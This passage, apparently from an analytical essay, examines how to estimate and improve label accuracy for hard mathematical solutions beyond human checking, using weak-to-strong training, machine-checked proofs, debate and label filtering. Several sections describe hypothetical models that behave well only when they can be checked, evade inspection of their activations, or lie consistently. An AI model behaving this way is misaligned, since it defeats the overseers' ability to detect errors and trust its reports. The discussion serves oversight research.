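| Hase and colleagues | Mostly people | A model given a few examples, or lightly trained | 70% to 100% of the gap recovered, falling to 57% for third-grade examples |
| Sun and colleagues | Competition levels | A judge of solutions | Better selection of solutions, but small gains from training on the judge's scores |
| Mallen and colleagues | Model errors, or features such as the size of the numbers | A probe on a model's activations | 75% of the gap recovered |
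| Kordi and colleagues | Thousands of models | A fully retrained model | Gains near the training difficulty, and sometimes losses far from it |

The studies suggest that easy labels can bring out knowledge a model already has, but are much less reliable for adding a new ability. Hase and colleagues propose this explanation. It would explain why transfer is strong to college questions, whose subject matter the model had probably learned in pretraining, and weak to questions that most models can't answer. Even the encouraging results may overstate how well such methods work, since Canavan and colleagues found them much less reliable on datasets with misleading prominent features.

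For the 10,000 solutions, we should run the test on the 7,000 checkable solutions with the correction we intend to use, because we can't choose between these studies by which question set most resembles ours.

### The gap with no scored point beyond it

Even if a correction passes this test at every cut up to 0.7, it has been tested only on solutions that somebody could check. Moving the cut from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6 tests the correction across three gaps on the checkable side of the boundary, but we have no answers for scoring it across the gap that begins at 0.7. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that their results may not extend to questions for which almost no human effort could produce reliable labels, such as unsolved scientific ones.

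Distances on the two sides also may not be comparable, because another difficulty score could fit the checkable solutions equally well but stretch the gap beyond 0.7.

Models may also have seen the test answers before. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that Llama 2 had memorized some of its test questions, and Kordi and colleagues have the same concern about theirs. Suppose a correction is 60% accurate on new hard problems but has memorized the answers to 30% of the test. Its measured accuracy will be

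0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72,

and since it doesn't need easy labels to recall an answer, its curve may look flat. New or private test questions avoid this problem.

Pretraining could inflate results even if the data contained no exact copies of the test questions. Burns and colleagues point out that their models' pretraining data probably covered many of the test subjects, whereas a model can't learn an ability that exceeds any person's from people's answers. To test whether students could improve on their supervisors without this advantage, they took an image model pretrained only on unlabeled pictures and trained it on labels from a much weaker classifier. It recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap. This is good evidence that transfer doesn't require the answers to be in the pretraining data, although the task is still one that people can do.

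Human mistakes may also be easier for a strong model to imitate than the mistakes of the supervisors in the experiments, because GPT-4 learned from human writing, not from the predictions of small language models. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller ones did. But they warn that a future model could imitate human supervisors more easily, so the experiments may make weak-to-strong training look better than it will be.

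A correction that judges existing solutions well might still fail when we use it to train the model that writes them, because training searches for solutions that score highly. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post by Burns's co-author Jan Leike, describes robustness to this kind of training as an important question that the team hadn't yet studied. The drop to 10.7% in the mathematics experiment shows that this robustness can matter in practice. If we plan to train against the correction, the hidden-answer test should include that training and score the new solutions that the trained model writes.

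Leike's main objection is that a model may be able to tell when nobody will check its answers. He writes that when we apply weak-to-strong training to tasks we can't evaluate, we are taking a "leap of faith on generalization". He expects superhuman models to understand when this is happening, so he considers it "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us".

A hidden-answer test can miss this. Suppose one model gives its best judgment of every solution. Another does the same when a solution looks checkable, but approves every solution that looks too hard for people to check. The solutions between 0.4 and 0.7 still look like ordinary mathematics that an expert could judge, even though we withhold their answers from the training method. Both models therefore get the same scores at every cut. Those scores can't change how likely we think each model is, by the same Bayesian argument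 that applied to truthful models and imitators.

We could include problems that look uncheckable but whose answers we secretly know. For example, the product of two large primes is very hard to factor, but whoever multiplied them knows the factors. This would catch a model that relies on how hard a problem looks, but not one that recognizes how people construct such problems. Also, few research questions can be built backwards from their answers.

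The experiment by Mallen and colleagues is more encouraging. Their models gave wrong answers when the prompt contained the name Bob, yet probes trained on prompts without that name still recovered most of the truth from the activations. A detector trained only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt could also distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's, with an average score of up to 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. But the trigger was just a name in the prompt, and training did not reward the models for hiding the truth. The truth might be much harder to recover from the activations of a model that had learned to evade inspection.

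Leike says he isn't a fan of taking this leap, but he still sees uses for weak-to-strong training. We could use it to check models trained in other ways, or to reduce the number of human labels other methods need. He also proposes comparing a model's answers with those of copies trained on weak labels, as one of many consistency checks. Each additional check makes it harder for a model to lie without contradicting itself. A model that passes all of them is either truthful or, in his words, "an incredibly consistent liar".

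### How much repeated success is worth

A defender of extrapolation can reply that science always goes beyond its data. We trust a method in a new case because it has worked in many others, especially if those cases differed from one another. By this reasoning, a correction that succeeded across many cuts, subjects and models is more likely to succeed than fail on the next gap.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks hidden-answer tests are worthless, but we can work out roughly how far it goes. Suppose a correction passes 20 independent tests without a failure. If the next gap is like the ones we tested, the 95% upper limit on its chance of failure is

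1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

It would take 59 successes in a row to bring that limit below 5%, and the tests have to be independent. Ten cuts through one set of mathematics problems are not independent, because they share most of their data and the same pretrained model may have the same strengths at every cut. Testing different subjects, models and kinds of mistake is much more useful than adding cuts.

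The calculation also assumes that the last gap is like the others, which is what Leike and others doubt. Suppose we think there is an 80% chance that it is. Using Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success after n successes as (n + 1)/(n + 2), we would put the chance of success in that case at 21/22, or about 95%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the boundary of human checking is different in some way that doesn't affect the tests, and that the correction would then work half the time. The overall chance of success is

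0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.86.

After 1,000 successes it would still be just under 0.90. More tests of the same kind can never raise it above 0.90, because they don't show whether the boundary is different. The 80% and 50% are invented, and someone who thinks models are likely to behave differently when nobody can check would choose lower numbers. But a limit exists for anyone who gives that possibility some weight.

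We can learn something about the boundary of trusted labels by putting the test's cutoff where some group of people can no longer judge the solutions, which an arbitrary cut at 0.4 doesn't do. We could have students check the solutions, fit the correction only on those they can judge, and use experts' verdicts to score it on the rest. Mallen and colleagues relate their experiments to this idea, called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who score it. If corrections kept working past the limits of students, then of ordinary graduates, then of specialists in other fields, it would be less plausible that something unusual happens at the limit of the best experts. We would learn less from such tests about a model that behaves well whenever anyone can check its work, because experts can still check the work in these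 tests.

The size of the gap in ability matters too. Leike suggests aiming to align models with up to about four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) more effective pretraining compute than human-level ones. Burns and colleagues studied differences of around seven orders of magnitude, which more than covers that range in compute, but their results on chess and human preferences were poor for large differences. Leike also calls his number a rough educated guess and compute an imperfect measure of ability.

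The record also includes failures. Students recovered little of the performance gap on human preferences, did worse than their supervisors on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image, and sometimes lost accuracy when they trained on questions of very different difficulty. The evidence is strongest for small gaps in difficulty in subjects the model already knows well, and weakest for open-ended work such as research, where even checkable examples are scarce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses using AI-assisted human oversight to find out whether a model's training has carried over to such tasks, but says it is unclear whether the existing proposals would work.

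A low, flat error curve across several subjects and groups of checkers would justify using the corrected labels for the 3,000 hard solutions, rather than the original weak labels, when a mistake would do little harm. It would not be enough evidence to report the measured 5% error as the error rate on the hard solutions, or to give that rate a margin of error as narrow as the checkable solutions allow.

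## Making some of the uncheckable cases checkable

Hidden-answer tests stop at the boundary of human checking. To learn about the solutions beyond it, we need trusted labels for some of them, and even a few are worth a lot. Suppose we draw 60 of the 3,000 hard solutions at random and, at great cost, get a reliable verdict on each. The margin of error for the weak labels' accuracy on hard solutions is then at most

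1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.127,

or 12.7 points either way. Hard solutions make up 30% of the pool, so the margin for the whole pool is 0.3 × 12.7, or about 3.8 points. If 42 of the 60 weak labels turned out to be right, we would estimate 70% accuracy on hard solutions and 85.4% over the pool. The interval around that second figure is less than 8 points wide, compared with 30 for the worst-case range. (This treats the 92% on easier solutions as exact. Including the sampling error from those 500 labels raises the margin to about 4.1 points.)

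The gain depends on drawing the 60 at random. A random draw gives every hard solution a 1-in-50 chance of a trusted label, which restores positivity, and each verdict then represents 50 solutions. Spending the money on the 60 easiest of the hard solutions would only move the boundary to 0.706, because their difficulties lie between 0.700 and 0.706. The other 2,940 would still have no chance of a label, and the worst-case range would shrink from 30 points to 29.4.

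Dropping the solutions the experts can't judge causes the same problem. Suppose the experts reach a verdict on only 45 of the 60, and the weak labels are right for 33 of those. Dropping the other 15 gives an accuracy of 73%. If we keep them, the accuracy on all 60 could be anywhere from 55%, if the weak labels are wrong on all 15, to 80%, if they are right on all 15.

First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI models on research problems, gives some idea of the money and expert time such labels require. According to Scientific American, the team paid expert graders, who met for two days to intensively review the models' answers to ten problems. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. When no amount of expert time is enough to judge an answer, the labels have to come from another source.

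### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. A proof written in Lean can therefore get a trusted label even if nobody understands the argument. The best-known example is a 166-page proof by an OpenAI model about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it.

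It may not require much human time either. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find that proof and 17 more to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. John D. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) gives a rough estimate of 132,800 person-hours to formalize the paper by hand, assuming that research papers take 20 times as much effort per page as undergraduate textbooks. At 17 hours each, formalizing and verifying 60 hard solutions would take about 1,020 hours of machine time.

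On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A reader could treat the formalized results as a sample and conclude that the rest are probably just as good.

Only a correct result can get a valid formal proof, so every wrong result stays in the unformalized group, even if someone has tried to formalize it. Suppose that 90 of every 100 main results are right and that OpenAI has formalized 42. The 10 wrong results are then among the other 58, or 17% of them. If only 70 of every 100 were right, 52% of the unformalized results would be wrong. The 42 formal proofs would look the same in both cases, so from them alone we can conclude only that at least 42% of the results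 are right.

Formalization is also easier in fields whose basic concepts are already in Lean's library, so the formalized results may come from different fields than the rest. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area. He found only seven notable, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

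OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. He expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but worries about the majority that have not been formalized, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

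OpenAI had formalized every result in a smaller August 2026 release, described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Each of the ten results therefore has a trusted label, but we can't use these labels to estimate the model's error rate unless we know how OpenAI chose the results.

A better way to learn about the unformalized results would be to draw 60 at random, try hard to formalize each one, and report the failures too. Drawing families instead of individual results would be safer, because results in the same family can depend on one another. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one also invalidated a construction that the other two used.

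Even this audit would probably give only a lower limit on the share of the sample that is right. If 25 of the 60 attempts succeed, that share is at least about 42%, but the other 35 could be wrong or merely hard to formalize. Lean can confirm that a claim is false if someone proves its negation, but this method can't expose a faulty proof of a true theorem.

### What the certificate covers

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a theorem about differences can have a valid proof and still not mean what was intended. Using Lean still saves people work, because reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. Epoch AI describes a theorem-proving test, ProofBench, that divides the work this way.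 A team of Lean experts prepared and vetted the formal statements, and the computer checks the proofs that models write for them.

The formal proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and Lean accepted the proof, but a grader should still mark the written solution wrong.

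Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. To control a certain number of derivatives of one function, a lemma in the paper needs four more derivatives of another function, whereas the closest Lean version needs five. Another estimate has a different bound and a different argument in Lean. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times.

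Whether a certificate can supply a trusted label depends on what the label is about. A certificate with the right statement is enough to label a theorem as true, but using it to label a model's written reasoning as sound can produce a false trusted label, because the translator may have repaired a mistake in the reasoning. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in general, translating mathematical text faithfully is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This is a worst-case result, and people can still compare a particular proof with its translation.

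Running a program is a similar check. Yang and colleagues group execution results with formal acceptance because both come from outside the model being judged. A program that passes its tests has given the right output on the tested inputs, but people must assume that the tests cover the behavior they care about.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some cases that no expert can judge today will be settled later by their outcomes, such as whether a forecast comes true or whether patients on a new diet get healthier. If we draw 60 such cases at random and wait for every outcome, each case has a chance of getting a trusted label that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Paleka and colleagues could compare the consistency of language-model forecasters with their accuracy only because some of the events had already been decided.

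We should wait until all 60 questions have final answers before scoring them. In 2027, a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can have a final answer only if the event has already happened. If we scored only the answered questions then, every 2030 question we counted would be a yes.

Decisions can also keep us from seeing outcomes. If a hospital tries only the treatments that graders approve, it will never find out which rejected ones would have worked. The rejected treatments have zero chance of getting a trusted label, however long we wait. The hospital could try some of them at random, but not if a mistake could kill someone.

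We also have to assume that the outcome measures what we care about. A plan can succeed by luck, and a harmful side effect may take longer to appear than we are willing to wait.

Waiting works badly for mathematics because a wrong proof causes no event that reveals the mistake, so someone has to find it. The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the 722, but this is only a lower limit on the share with serious errors, and it depends on who has checked them. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts. An error in a manuscript that nobody can follow could remain uncorrected for years.

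### Breaking a judgment into parts

A solution may be uncheckable only because it is too long for anyone to read. We could then split it into short steps, have people check each one, and accept the solution if every step passes.

Mistaken rejections add up quickly. Suppose a solution has 200 steps and the checkers wrongly reject 1% of sound ones. A correct solution then passes with probability

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13,

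so the procedure rejects 87% of correct solutions. To pass 95% of them, the checkers would have to reject fewer than about 1 in 3,900 sound steps. A second look at the rejected steps would help, since it is often manageable to decide whether one alleged error is real, as Marro and colleagues pointed out. Missed errors don't add up in the same way. If a solution has a single bad step, only the checker of that step has to catch it.

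The method assumes that every flaw is visible in some part and that the parts fit together. They might not fit in the case of the Navier–Stokes lemma if one person correctly checks the version that needs five extra derivatives, while another checks a later step that relies on the version needing four. Neither has made a mistake, but nobody has checked the stronger, four-derivative version. Lean would catch this because it also checks the connections between steps.

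A programming experiment provides good evidence that decomposition helps people. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to split faulty programs into pieces that people could repair more easily (*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, 2024). With this help, non-experts solved 33.3% more problems and matched unassisted experts. But the problems had known answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a bad decomposition when nobody knows the answer.

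Models could also do some of the checking. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh describes a person who breaks a task into subtasks and gives them to copies of a language model. A stronger model then learns to imitate the person and the copies working together. Ansh suggests adding noise to the labels, in the hope that the stronger model learns something more robust than how to imitate its supervisors. If the person can't check a copy's answer to a subtask, though, the final label still depends on an untested assumption that the answer is right.

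### Debate before a human judge

Another approach is to have two models argue for opposite answers while a human judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Suppose a solution has a million steps, arranged in ten main parts that each have ten smaller parts, and so on for six levels. If the solution is wrong, the model arguing against it names the main part that contains the error, then the smaller part within it, and so on. After six rounds, the models disagree about a single step, and the judge only has to check that step.

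Irving and colleagues express this idea in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They imagine a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With one adviser, the judge can verify answers to problems in NP, where a right answer has a short proof. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

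Perfect play is a strong assumption, because the honest debater may know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the bad step. A dishonest debater could exploit this by hiding one error among 1,000 plausible steps. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover model breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator model gives each a probability. The estimator can therefore express doubt without locating the error. The paper proves that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent, provided the argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much.

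Long proofs often aren't stable in this sense. If a conclusion needs all of 1,000 independent steps, lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability that they all hold to about 37%. The guarantee would then require a different argument for the same theorem, one that doesn't depend on every step in a long sequence being correct.

Early debate experiments mostly used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer such questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had people debate each other, and judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and model judges 76%, compared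 with 60% and 48% without any help. The researchers also generated several versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most convincing. This made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, and it made the judges more accurate.

In these experiments, the judges lacked information rather than ability, since they could have answered the questions themselves by reading the story. Kenton and colleagues tested this difference in 2024 with weaker models judging stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than by answering directly when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. The 3,000 hard solutions are of the second type, because the judge can see the whole proof but can't follow it.

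Debate also works less well as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured how often a weaker model could oversee a stronger one in four games. At a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players, the stronger side would normally win about ten games in eleven. At that gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and at most 13.5% in the other games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that oversight success fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger. It also cites an earlier finding that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize but are also better critics, so the outcome may depend on which effect grows faster.

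The newest results with human judges are encouraging but modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, in which debate raised overall accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges at that level can supply better weak labels, but not trusted ones. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper describes as transfer, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence that the benefit carried over. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%.

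A critic could object that judges will side with the more persuasive speaker. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results are a good reason not to rely on a judge who hears from only one AI adviser.

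The preprint doesn't show that judged debates fail. It compares AI systems with people, whereas a debate sets one AI system against another of similar skill. A donation also has no right answer we could use to score the judge. A debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood when both sides argue equally well. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that the truth was easier to defend for questions about a story, where a debater can quote the relevant passage. For a proof that the judge can't follow, a debater may have nothing comparable to quote, and the judge can only guess if both sides sound equally convincing.

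### Where the assumption ends up

| Source of the verdict | What we still have to assume |
|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement means what we intended, and the written reasoning matches if we want to judge that too |
| Observed outcome | The outcome measures what we care about, and we see it for every case drawn |
| Checked parts | Every flaw is visible in some part, the parts fit together, and any AI assistants are right |
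| Judged debate | The truth is easier to defend than a falsehood before this judge |

Machine-checked proofs and observed outcomes can restore positivity for the kinds of case they can settle, as long as we choose cases at random and count the unresolved ones. Decomposition can also restore it, but only if people can check every part and every connection between the parts. If they can't, we still rely on an untested assumption about the decomposition or the assistant, just as debate relies on one about the judge.

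Debate could still be useful because an audit can measure its errors. Suppose we get reliable verdicts on 60 random hard solutions, hold a debate about each, and find that the judge is right on 51. We can then estimate the judge's accuracy on hard solutions at 85%, give or take 9 points, without assuming anything about how judges perform on harder cases. We could then run inexpensive debates on the other 2,940 and have an estimate of how often the judge is wrong. This wouldn't work for kinds of solutions that no reliable check, including formal proof, can settle.

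For work of that kind, Ansh suggests training models on equally difficult problems in a field where people can evaluate the results. For example, secure cryptography may be as hard as AI safety research but easier to evaluate, because people have worked on it for longer. We would then extrapolate from one subject to another instead of from easy problems to hard ones, which Ansh expects to be easier if the subjects are similar. Positivity would still fail for the original work. A model could also recognize which field it is working in and behave well only in the one where people can evaluate it.

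## Choosing what to train on and what to claim

Suppose we have no audit yet, so the 3,000 hard solutions carry only the graders' marks. We want to train a strong model to judge solutions and must decide what to do with the hard ones.

| Choice | What we assume about the hard solutions | Would a failure show? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | What the model learns from easier solutions carries over to them | No |
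| Keep the graders' marks | The marks are accurate enough to do more good than harm | No |
| Apply the correction from easier cases | It works as well beyond difficulty 0.7 as before it | Only if it already gets worse below 0.7 |
| Let the strong model label them | The model knows which ones are right, and its labels report this | Sometimes, as contradictions |
| Train on ranges | The ranges contain the true values as often as they do for easier cases | No |

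Dropping the hard solutions avoids extrapolation only if we also stop making claims about them. Zivich and colleagues describe this as redefining the target population, so that the claim covers only the kinds of case where positivity holds. They also suggest changing the question. We can learn how well a model would do under a plan that uses it for the checkable 7,000 solutions and leaves the rest to whatever we do now, even though we can't learn how well it judges all 10,000. If we drop the hard solutions from training and then use the model on them anyway, we are relying on easy-to-hard generalization.

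If we let the strong model label the hard solutions, a probe trained without labels can separate them into two groups, but we won't know which group contains the correct solutions. Canavan and colleagues chose the direction of their fully unsupervised probes, meaning which group to call correct, by checking which scored better against the true answers. We have no true answers for the hard solutions. If we choose the wrong direction, a probe that separates them with 90% accuracy will give us labels that are 10% accurate. We can use labels for easier solutions to choose the direction, if we assume that it stays the same for hard ones.

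### What the hard labels are worth

Let's count a right label as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a dropped one as 0. If a share a of the graders' marks on hard solutions is right, keeping the marks is worth

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

per label. Without assumptions, a can be anything from 0 to 1, so keeping them is worth anywhere from −1 to +1. If we accept the slope limit L = 1, at least 75% of the marks are right, so keeping them is worth at least +0.5 per label, or 1,500 in total.

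But a wrong label may do more harm than a right one does good. If the harm is k times the good, keeping the marks has a net benefit of a − k(1 − a) per label, where a is the fraction of labels that are right. This is positive only when a is above k/(k + 1).

| Cost of a wrong label (k) | Accuracy needed to break even | Lowest worth per label if L = 1 | Largest L at which keeping all the marks can't lose |
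|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.5 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.5 | 0 |

If a wrong label does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, labels must be more than 90% accurate to give a net benefit. Accuracy is 90% where the checks stop, and any slope limit L above zero allows it to fall from there, so no such limit can guarantee a benefit. Even if accuracy continued along its straight line, it would average 89.1%, and we would lose about 0.09 per label, counting the gain from a right label as 1.

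We can keep only some of the marks. Suppose a right label adds 1 unit of value, a wrong label subtracts 3, and L is 1. Keeping all 3,000 marks guarantees only that we break even. If we keep the 1,500 nearest the boundary, their average accuracy is at least 82.5%, so they add at least 0.30 each on average, or 450 in total. If a wrong label subtracts 9, no group of marks is guaranteed to add value, because no mark beyond the boundary is guaranteed to be 90% accurate.

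The evidence about the marks is the same in every row of the table, so we can't say whether labels are good enough without knowing what someone will use them for and how serious a mistake would be. Someone ranking practice problems and someone approving proofs for safety-critical software could accept the same slope limit and still make opposite decisions.

Corrected labels may be worth more than the original marks. In the invented hidden-answer test, Correction A was wrong 5% of the time at every distance from the cut. Suppose that rate holds beyond 0.7, and a wrong label does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. Each corrected label there is then worth 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = +0.5 on average. At a 10% error rate, the average value would be zero.

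These payoffs are a simplified picture of training. Wrong labels that follow a pattern probably do more damage than the same number of scattered ones, because a model can learn the pattern. A wrong label may also be partly useful. *Guiding Through Complexity* (2024) compares training on full solutions to hard mathematics tasks with training on more accurate solutions to their subtasks. Even with wrong outcomes in 90% of the hard-task data and only 10% of the subtask data, models trained on the hard-task data scored about 11% higher on one mathematics test and 17% higher on another.

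That seems to conflict with Hase and colleagues' finding that fairly clean high-school labels can beat noisier college ones. But a worked solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound steps, whereas a mistaken "right" or "wrong" mark contains nothing else to learn from. I expect errors to matter more in the graders' marks than they did in *Guiding Through Complexity*.

### Choosing labels one at a time

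We could try to pick out the reliable marks among the 3,000. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) do this with a small neural network that predicts from the weak supervisor's internal activations whether each of its labels is right. They train the network on a labeled set of questions, use it to score the weak labels on an unlabeled set, and train the strong student only on the labels with the highest scores.

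In their mathematics experiment, the network learned from a standard set of competition problems and then filtered labels for a harder set. Training on filtered labels from the smallest supervisor raised the score of a student with 8 billion parameters from 18.9% to 26.6% on a separate competition test, compared with 27.4% after training on true answers. But training on the unfiltered labels raised it to 26.0%, so the filter added only 0.6 points. The filter helped a student half that size more, raising its score from 19.6% to 22.0%.

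Only 69% of the labels the filter kept on the harder problems were right, compared with 95% in another experiment on the standard set and 98% on general-knowledge questions. The students still did well, so training seems to work even when many labels are wrong, but a 31% error rate is too high for someone who needs each label to be right.

Filtering also tends to remove hard cases. On chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings, the network mostly kept labels for easier puzzles. To test whether this explained the benefit, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on randomly picked puzzles with the same mix of difficulties. This helped the two smaller students but not the two larger ones, so the filter was doing more than selecting easy puzzles. Filtering our 3,000 solutions could still discard most of the cases we wanted the model to learn about.

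Uzunoğlu and colleagues also give a rule for deciding how many labels to keep. For each possible cutoff, it takes the error rate among the n labels above the cutoff in a small trusted set, and adds a margin:

upper limit = measured error rate + √(log(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. The rule keeps as many labels as possible while the limit stays below a target, such as 10%. In their example it kept 16% of the pool. (They treat this as a practical rule, because trying many cutoffs weakens the guarantee.)

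The trusted set has to come from the same kind of case as the labels we are filtering, so we can't use the rule on hard solutions without an audit. If we can do one, we should fix the cutoff first and then draw solutions to audit at random from those the filter keeps. If 29 of these all have correct labels, the error rate among the kept labels is probably below 10%, since at a 10% error rate we would see 29 correct labels in a row only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). If we drew from all 3,000 solutions instead and the filter kept 16%, we would need about 180 audits to get 29 from the kept set.

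### When the strong model overrules the weak label

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replace doubtful weak labels instead of discarding them. (This is a third researcher named Lang.) The method has four steps:

1. Have the strong model answer questions whose true answers are known.
2. Train it to predict, from a question alone, whether it will answer correctly. This prediction is called P(IK), for "the probability that I know".
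3. On new questions, use the strong model's own label wherever P(IK) is above 0.8.
4. Elsewhere, keep the weak label but move it slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

The test used three sets of questions, with a 14-billion-parameter student and a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor. P(IK) came from training on ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Questions | Ordinary weak-to-strong training | Selective training | Training on true labels |
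|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 88.1% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Reading, yes or no | 80.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Reading, common sense | 81.4% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

Selective training also did better than five methods that were more elaborate, although on the yes-or-no questions it beat the best of them by less than 0.1 points.

For hard cases, the method works only if P(IK) stays accurate on questions unlike those it was trained on. Lang and colleagues measured how often it ranked a question the model could answer above one it couldn't, so guessing would score 50%. After training on ARC, it scored 89% on the science questions and about 80% on the two reading sets. On the two hardest sets, it scored 64% on common-sense reasoning and 48% on school mathematics. Even when P(IK) was trained on the school mathematics problems, it scored only 69% on them.

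Lang and colleagues describe this as decent generalization, which seems fair for the science and reading questions. But the 48% on mathematics is slightly worse than guessing, and our 10,000 solutions are all mathematical. If P(IK) failed in the same way on the hard ones, the strong model would overrule the graders roughly at random, and we would have no trusted labels with which to detect the failure.

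The method also keeps the weak label wherever the strong model has low confidence in its own answer. Those are often the hardest cases, where the weak labels may also be least accurate. When neither the label nor the model's answer is likely to be right, it could be better to drop the case from the training set.

### Training on ranges

Another possibility is to give each hard solution a range of possible values instead of a single label. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, adapt a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each question and learns to favor those that score above the group's average. Their method uses a small labeled set to build a range for each unlabeled answer:

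1. A judge model rates the answer on five points, such as whether it can verify the result and how many other answers agree. Each rating is 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. A second model, trained on labeled answers, turns the ratings into a predicted reward between 0 and 1.
3. Other labeled answers show how large the prediction errors usually are. Errors count for more if they come from ratings that are common among the new answers.
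4. The range extends far enough on each side of the prediction to contain the true reward about 90% of the time.

Each answer's training signal then comes from comparing its range with the others in its group of G answers. With c for the midpoint of a range and h for half its width, the signal for answer i is

(1/G) · Σⱼ λ(cᵢ − cⱼ) / (hᵢ + hⱼ + λ),

where λ controls how much width matters. Wide ranges reduce the weight of a comparison. If every range shrinks to a point, the signal is simply the answer's reward minus the group average.

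The range method can change which answers training encourages. In one group of eight, a wrong answer had a range of 0 to 0.12, six right answers had ranges of 0.71 to 1, and another right answer had a range of 0.48 to 1. With midpoints alone, the signal for that last answer is about −0.002. With λ = 1, the range method changes it to about +0.003. The positive sign is correct, but both signals are so small that this answer would hardly affect training.

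In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,024 labeled mathematics questions and 1,024 unlabeled questions from a broad exam. It averaged 42.7% on mathematics tests and 56.6% on tests in other subjects. The best competing method using the same mix of labeled and unlabeled questions reached 40.6% and 52.9%, and a model trained with labels for all the questions reached 41.9% and 57.8%. These are good results for half the labels, but each figure comes from a single training run. In a smaller test with three runs per method, Range-GRPO averaged 39.4% and the next best method 31.8%, with standard deviations of 8 and 14 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

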